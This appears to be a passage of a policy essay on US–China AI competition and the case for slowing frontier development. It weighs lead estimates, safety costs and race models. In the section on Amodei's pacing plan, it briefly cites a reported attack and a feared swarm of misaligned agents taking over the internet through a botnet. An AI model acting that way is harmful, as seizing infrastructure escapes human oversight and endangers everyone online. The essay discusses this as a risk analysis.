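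China's leaders haven't proposed a mutual slowdown either, which is slightly stronger evidence than the labs' silence that China won't slow down. They have had several occasions to suggest one, most obviously when American executives were asking for it and Trump was resisting. They could have embarrassed Washington without giving up much. They may have kept quiet because they don't want to slow down, or because a country that is behind has less to gain from a pause that keeps it there. A Chinese leader might also reasonably suspect that the United States would use any pause to strengthen its controls on chips.

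Sceptics have a stronger case on verification. Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not. It relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and a foreign government would find it hard to check most of these. American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors, which makes a verified agreement even harder to reach.

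Schaefer's view of what might change Beijing's mind is also discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty. She thinks a major security incident could lead China to restrict open-weight releases. That would be a big change, because open models have become part of its foreign policy, and about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones. But judging by how China handled COVID-19, she expects it would restrict access without sharing what had happened.

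If she is right, China might suddenly restrict its AI for its own reasons, and American officials might not find out why. People who say China will never slow down overlook this possibility. But a government that hides its worst incident would be a difficult partner in an agreement that depends on openness.

China's response to a concrete offer would be better evidence of its intentions than editorials are. If Washington proposed equal limits with inspections on both sides and Beijing refused to discuss them, that would be good evidence that Beijing does not want a mutual slowdown. There would be good evidence that Beijing is willing to accept some of the drawbacks of restraint if a Chinese regulator stopped a lab from releasing a model's weights because of a dangerous-capability test.

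### Whether the labs are racing at all

The labs may instead say little about the dangers of superintelligence because they aren't trying to build it. A company that sells cheap programming models has no more reason to discuss human extinction than one that sells accounting software. If this is why the labs are silent, China has less to slow down than Americans assume.

The evidence for this includes the government's AI plans, which focus on applications and leave out AGI, and Tse's impression that people in Chinese companies talk less than Westerners about when AGI will arrive.

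China's attitude to American chips also suggests that its government expects AI to develop slowly. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, but Bessent said in November 2026 that they had ordered very few. Schneider thinks the low orders make sense for a government with that expectation, because China can do without foreign chips for a while as it builds its own industry. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would probably want every chip it could get.

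Bessent instead attributed the lack of orders to China's effort to build its own chip industry. A country preparing for a long race might do the same, especially if it thought Washington could cut off supplies at any time. The lack of orders may also be weak evidence of what the labs want. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. It would have had little reason to do so unless it thought Chinese companies wanted those chips.

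The stronger objection is that several labs state their goals openly. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and Tang Jie of Z.ai has named superintelligence as a goal. A company that only wanted to sell useful software would have no need to say this. These labs mostly don't discuss the danger, and a lack of ambition can't explain that omission if their ambition is public.

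One possible answer is that "AGI" means something more modest in China. Graylin found that labs there use it for AI that can do human work, and a founder might also use the word to attract researchers and investors. This explanation fits DeepSeek fairly well, since its aim of general AI need not include a machine far beyond human control, but it fits Tang poorly because superintelligence is hard to interpret as an ordinary product.

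The labs' motives may also matter less than this debate suggests. Zakaria said Kimi K3 had shattered the illusion that the United States was pulling steadily away from China. Even if Moonshot built it only to win programming customers, it would be just as good at cyberattacks. A lab that improves its agents every few months to keep up with competitors could reach dangerous capabilities without anyone there deciding to race for superintelligence.

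Silence can't show whether a lab is racing, because a lab that was racing and didn't care about the danger would say little about it, and so would a lab that wasn't racing. The chip orders, the state's plans and the founders' statements are better evidence, and they suggest that some of the companies are in more of a hurry than the government. This matters for whether China could slow down, because a government that mainly wants factories and hospitals to use AI would lose less from a delay in developing frontier models than the labs would.

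## Whether American policy follows if China will not slow down

Even if Chinese labs don't care about catastrophic risk and China will not slow down, the United States might still be right to slow down, because a country can give up part of its lead and still be ahead. It might even accept losing the lead if the extra safety were worth more. Amodei's proposal for pacing already allows for China not slowing down, so it is a good test of the argument's last step, that the United States therefore shouldn't slow down either.

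### Amodei's plan to slow down within the lead

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that companies have begun to use AI to build better AI (recursive self-improvement), which Amodei thinks has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

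He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He believes that today, an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would keep training models but take the time to make them safe, and outside evaluators based at each company would check their work. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

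China matters most to the limits among democracies. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, quotes Amodei as saying that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Amodei therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he backs, including keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, preventing the theft of models and stopping unauthorised distillation.

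The year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer than most estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones. American labs can't gain that much time by slowing down and still stay ahead unless their lead grows or China slows down too.

Anthropic has started with much less. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and Anthropic's voluntary steps. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

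If each legal wait delayed the American frontier by its full length, and China had no delays, a lead of six and a half months would run out by the third or fourth new model. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since a lab could keep working during the wait with help from its older models.

### How large the lead is

Estimates of the American lead depend on whether they compare models or computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind, but estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. In 2025, Scott Alexander estimated the computing advantage at ten times in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine times.

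| Source | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Scores on dozens of AI tests | About 6.5 months |
| David Sacks, June 2026 | Not specified | 6 to 9 months |
| CAISI, on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Release dates of equally good models | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber tasks |
| Astral Codex Ten | Computing power, 2025 | 10 times, worth 1 to 2 years |
| Parrack | Computing power, October 2026 | About 9 times |
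| 80,000 Hours | Computing power, 2026 | About 16 times |

Other evaluations are harder to express as a gap in months. Qian points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has consistently shown China nowhere close to catching up. UK AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 found a clear gap but did not estimate when China would close it.

Alexander expected a tenfold advantage in computing power to put American models one to two years ahead, but in most of the comparisons of models the lead is about half a year. Copying may explain some of the difference. Alexander thinks most advances in one country soon spread to the other or get stolen, and 80,000 Hours argues that China could not keep up without American help. If Chinese labs depend on American work, an American slowdown would delay them too, and the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the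 slowdown.

Smuggling also makes computing power hard to estimate. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate.

People can therefore choose the estimate that suits them. Sacks used the gap in months to argue that every month counts, while Parrack uses the gap in computing power to argue that the United States has room to slow down. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* cites both gaps, calling the lead in computing power substantial but saying Chinese labs are "not far behind" in model intelligence.

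### How large a lead would be enough

On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead so that it could feel comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. One way to get a larger lead is to advance American AI through recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to slow. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

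Some of the Chinese advantages that people count have little to do with frontier models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it lacks the advanced chips to use that power for AI. Americans also worry about Chinese researchers going home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025. Such advantages might matter over a decade, but China would not have time to exploit them during a pause of a few months.

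Qian's question has an answer once somebody specifies the slowdown. The American lead has to be longer than the delay the slowdown would cause, with a margin in case the estimate of the lead is wrong. If the lead is two months shorter than 80,000 Hours estimates, it is still about four and a half months, which is enough for one 90-day wait but not nearly enough for a year.

Amodei seems to have moved some way towards this answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei now says the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But Amodei also backs three bills to restrain China, and Mowshowitz mentions no figure for how large the lead would need to be.

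### What safety rules would cost

Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten argues that the safety rules discussed in 2025 would have cost the United States almost nothing. Bills such as California's SB 53 mainly required the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous capabilities and report alarming results. He allowed $25 million for a company's testing and guessed that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that delays and complexity might bring the figure to 1%. Stricter rules might add another 1%, and the combined 2% would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times.

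If ten times the computing power is worth one to two years, as he assumes, and each doubling is worth the same amount of time, that loss would set American labs back three to six days. He thinks that selling China advanced chips could cut the US advantage in computing power to about twofold. By the same conversion, this would shorten the US lead by roughly 8 to 17 months. He finds it strange that Sacks opposed safety rules because of China but wanted to loosen export controls.

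Alexander's figures are a good reply to people who opposed SB 53 because of China, but a weaker one to opponents of pacing, because a 90-day wait would cause a delay of far more than a few days. He conceded that stricter rules might one day slow American AI substantially, and that competition with China would then be a relevant objection.

Parrack considers pacing, which he defines as running frontier research below full speed while continuing to put AI to use. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety and security and still keep pace with China afterwards.

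He adds that computing power also determines how many AI workers a country can run. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over as China. This assumes that American companies together match China's research computing only once. If three companies each matched it, the ratio would be 15, which is still very large. But the American advantage in research would shrink if China pooled its resources. Three or four Chinese labs of the size Parrack describes would together have about as much computing power as one leading American lab.

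Pacing might also delay development less than it seems to, because accidents cause delays too. Parrack notes that OpenAI has already lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

### The case for not slowing down at all

Someone who opposes any slowdown can accept these figures but object that some months matter more than others. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, a small lead could grow until the other country can no longer catch up. Goldstein and Salib call this momentum, and they accept that it makes racing more worthwhile for whoever is ahead. In 2025 they used the point against racing, assuming the two countries were level, but it favours racing if the United States is half a year ahead. Amodei's first reason for slowing down is that recursive self-improvement has begun, which is also a reason to fear losing the lead.

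The lead might also be less secure than it looks. Parrack concedes that the lead is worth little if China can steal American models or research secrets, and he says American labs are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign state. He wants to use the time gained from pacing to improve their security. But if the frontier moved more slowly, a stolen model would also stay valuable for longer.

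A company can often recover from an accident, but a Chinese lead in AI could be permanent. If so, by slowing down, the United States would risk an irreversible loss in return for a reduction in danger that nobody can measure. Leavy, who supports Trump's position, criticizes the plan in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

Bauschard (2026), a critic of the race, agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a slight advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination, and why anyone assumes that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make other sources of strength irrelevant. The second question is the better reply to the argument from momentum, because the faster AI improves itself, the more dangerous an American mistake becomes.

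The argument against slowing down is strong when applied to a long pause by the United States alone, but much weaker when applied to a delay of a few weeks. In either case, it does not depend on whether Chinese labs publish safety tests.

### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose that without an American slowdown, American systems have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and China has a 10% chance of taking the lead. If the United States slows down, the first chance falls to 6% and the second rises to 20%. Let the harm of the catastrophe be 1 and the harm of Chinese leadership be r.

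Expected harm without slowing = 0.10 + 0.10r

Expected harm with slowing = 0.06 + 0.20r

Slowing down reduces expected harm by 0.04 but adds 0.10r, where r is how bad Chinese leadership would be relative to the catastrophe. Slowing down is therefore better only if r is below 0.4.

People will disagree a great deal about r, partly because "catastrophe" can mean different things. Someone who takes it to mean human extinction might put r far below 0.4, while someone thinking of a very expensive cyberattack might put it above 1. People also disagree about life under Chinese leadership. The essay *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* tentatively suggests that a Communist Party made secure by AI might allow somewhat more personal freedom than it does now, but concedes that entrenched authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control.

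The labs' silence matters here because a careless leader would be worse than a careful one. Suppose that China leading in AI without causing a catastrophe is 0.2 times as bad as the catastrophe. Suppose also that China has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe of its own if it leads carefully, and a 30% chance if it leads carelessly. Then r is 0.28 for a careful China and 0.44 for a careless one. With these numbers, people should support the slowdown if they are certain that China would be careful, but oppose it if they are certain that China would be careless.

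But silence is far from conclusive. In the earlier example, it lowered the chance that a lab takes catastrophic risk seriously from 52% to about 47%. If the labs' attitude represents China's, this raises r by less than 0.01, to about 0.365, and slowing down is still better. The decision would change only if the chance that the labs take the risk seriously fell below 25%.

The slowdown's effect on China's chance of leading matters much more. In each row of the table, the slowdown reduces the risk of catastrophe by the same four points, but the amount it raises China's chance of leading varies.

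| Rise in the chance of Chinese leadership | Slowing down is better if r is |
|---|---|
| None | Anything |
| 2 percentage points | Below 2 |
| 5 percentage points | Below 0.8 |
| 10 percentage points | Below 0.4 |
| 20 percentage points | Below 0.2 |

The first row covers a slowdown that stays safely within the American lead. China's chance of leading is then 10% whether or not the United States slows down, so neither the carelessness of Chinese labs nor their silence affects the decision. Nobody can be sure exactly how large the lead is, so the second row may be more realistic. Even there, Chinese leadership would have to be more than twice as bad as the catastrophe to justify continuing at full speed.

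Someone who believes in momentum would choose one of the lower rows. Others might doubt that companies would use the extra time well. If slowing down cut the risk of catastrophe by only one point and helped China by ten, r would have to be below 0.1 for slowing down to be worthwhile.

### What race models say about a rival

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put the same ratio into a formal model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Teams compete to be first with a transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team whose capability minus care is highest wins. The winner's level of care is also the chance that its AI is safe.

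Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus a number called enmity. Enmity therefore equals r, the harm of the rival's victory relative to that of a catastrophe.

Take two teams that know each other's capability. If the team behind accepts defeat, its expected payoff is the leader's care multiplied by one minus enmity. It can instead overtake by being less careful than the leader, by slightly more than the size of the lead, and its expected payoff is then almost equal to its own care. Comparing the two payoffs gives the most care the leader can afford without tempting the other team to overtake:

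Affordable care = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader can set care no higher than 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of catastrophe. If enmity doubles to 0.8, that limit falls to 0.25.

In this model both teams understand the danger equally well, but a careless rival is easy to add. If the team behind thinks the chance of a catastrophe is only 80% of what it really is, and the lead and enmity are unchanged, that team is more willing to cut corners. This reduces the care the leader can take from 0.5 to 0.25. The result is the best formal support for people who worry about careless Chinese labs. But with a lead of 0.5, the leader could be fully careful whether or not its rival underestimated the danger.

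Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger can grow when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied races in which better performance makes winning more likely but not certain. They found that this knowledge can raise or lower the danger, because teams are under more pressure to cut corners when they learn that a rival is close and less when they learn that it is far away.

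The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a newer two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the harm from losing control of AI can outweigh the benefit of winning. Depending on the circumstances, both players pause, both race, or both would like to pause but don't trust each other. In the fourth case, the leader pauses while the player behind sprints to catch up. In the article's view, Amodei assumes this last case. In the model, that situation ends when the player behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting that player's supply of chips does not end it.

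The newspaper also connects the model to Scott Bessent's remark that if China led, "nothing else would matter". In the model, fewer agreements are worth making as the advantage players expect from winning grows.

These models treat each country as a single player and usually assume one decisive victory. But American labs also race against one another, and a country that falls behind in AI may still have factories, allies and nuclear weapons. The models help show which beliefs matter, but they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

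### How suspicion can feed itself

If the models are right, hostility that began with a misunderstanding can still make a race more dangerous. An American official might notice that Chinese labs publish no dangerous-capability tests, conclude that they are careless and call for faster development. Officials in Beijing might then decide that American talk of safety is a cover for containing China, and speed up too. Chinese labs would have even less reason to publish results that Americans could use against them, and their continued silence would seem to confirm the American official's conclusion.

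There is good evidence of suspicion on both sides. Chinese state media treated Amodei's essay as a scheme against China. In The Big Picture's *Chips, spies and a lame duck*, the podcaster Kaiser Kuo says it is not uncommon in China to believe that American hawks invented the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips. In July 2026, Semafor reported that the United States was threatening Chinese AI firms with sanctions and that Beijing was vowing to retaliate.

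Americans also draw conclusions from the Chinese government's inaction. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania wonders why a state that so readily suppresses potential harms, even smoking and cleavage in video games, isn't already trying to slow AI research.

Hostile language may make cooperation harder. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci objects to Amodei calling China authoritarian and a "grave danger". He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against common threats, though he admits the study did not cover political leaders. He also thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after such language, but Chinese and American officials held their first AI dialogue under Trump within about two weeks of the essay.

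It is harder to show that suspicion has made either side speed up. The clearest case is chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, China accelerated its own chip development after the United States cut exports. But China was reacting to the loss of its supplies, which would have been a good reason to build chips even if it had trusted American motives. There is no comparable evidence that the Chinese labs' silence has made the United States speed up. Few American politicians mention the silence, so it has probably played only a small part in any such cycle.

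People who see China as a real threat can reply that a government that intended to dominate the world with AI would also build its own chips, call American warnings a plot and keep test results private. Preparing for such a government would be prudent, even if the preparations made it more hostile.

Kuo (2026), in *The China Debate We're Not Having*, describes a conference where a moderator asked whether "rivalry" was the right word for relations between the United States and China in technology. One answer was yes, because both sides believe they are rivals. Samm Sacks replied that rivalry serves particular people and interests. Both answers could be right, since a sincere belief can also benefit some of the people who spread it.

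A government's response to a rival's restraint would be better evidence of its motives than its response to pressure. A government acting out of fear would have some reason to relax if its rival slowed down, while one that wanted to dominate would use the opportunity to get ahead. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were too short and reactive to be a good test.

### What to do under each reading of the silence

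| Reading | Policy it most favours | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The labs are careless | Export controls | They don't make the labs more careful |
| The labs test but don't publish | Asking them to disclose | Rivals may use the results against them |
| Beijing keeps the labs quiet | Talks between governments | Each side must be able to check the other's promises |
| The silence reveals little | Outside testing | It covers only the models that testers can get |

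The case for export controls is strongest if Chinese labs are careless, because a careless lab does less damage with fewer chips. But it doesn't depend on reading the labs' silence as carelessness. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. That argument applies to careful labs too. Controls can also give the United States the lead it would need to slow down, though some people in the Chinese industry say that the shortage of chips makes labs cut corners on safety.

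If the Chinese government keeps the labs quiet, pressing the labs would achieve little, and Washington would do better to raise the matter with Beijing. Any agreement would need verification, which both governments would want whatever they thought of the labs' silence. The New Indian Express is pessimistic about verification. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Data centres pose a similar problem, because one where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

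Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful. They expect the most powerful systems to need large, conspicuous facilities, and they think the two countries would have to be open only about their best models. They suggest a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, which would give both countries the strongest AI at the same time. Neither government seems likely to agree to this while they are fighting over chips. Devices that report a chip's location, which Astral Codex Ten mentions as a safety proposal, seem more realistic. They would help prevent smuggling now and could help monitor a pause later.

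Outside testing is useful whatever the labs' silence means, but it can help prevent a dangerous release only if testers get access before the weights are public, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3.

Asking the labs to disclose more would take little effort, but what Washington should ask for depends on how close the race is. A score on a cyberattack test shows whether a lab tests its model, but also how capable the model is. By Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's reasoning, proof that a rival is close could make both sides less careful. A safety framework reveals much less about capability. If a Chinese regulator or research institute asked for the frameworks to be published, the labs could not easily dismiss the request as an American trick, and a refusal would be more informative than their current silence.
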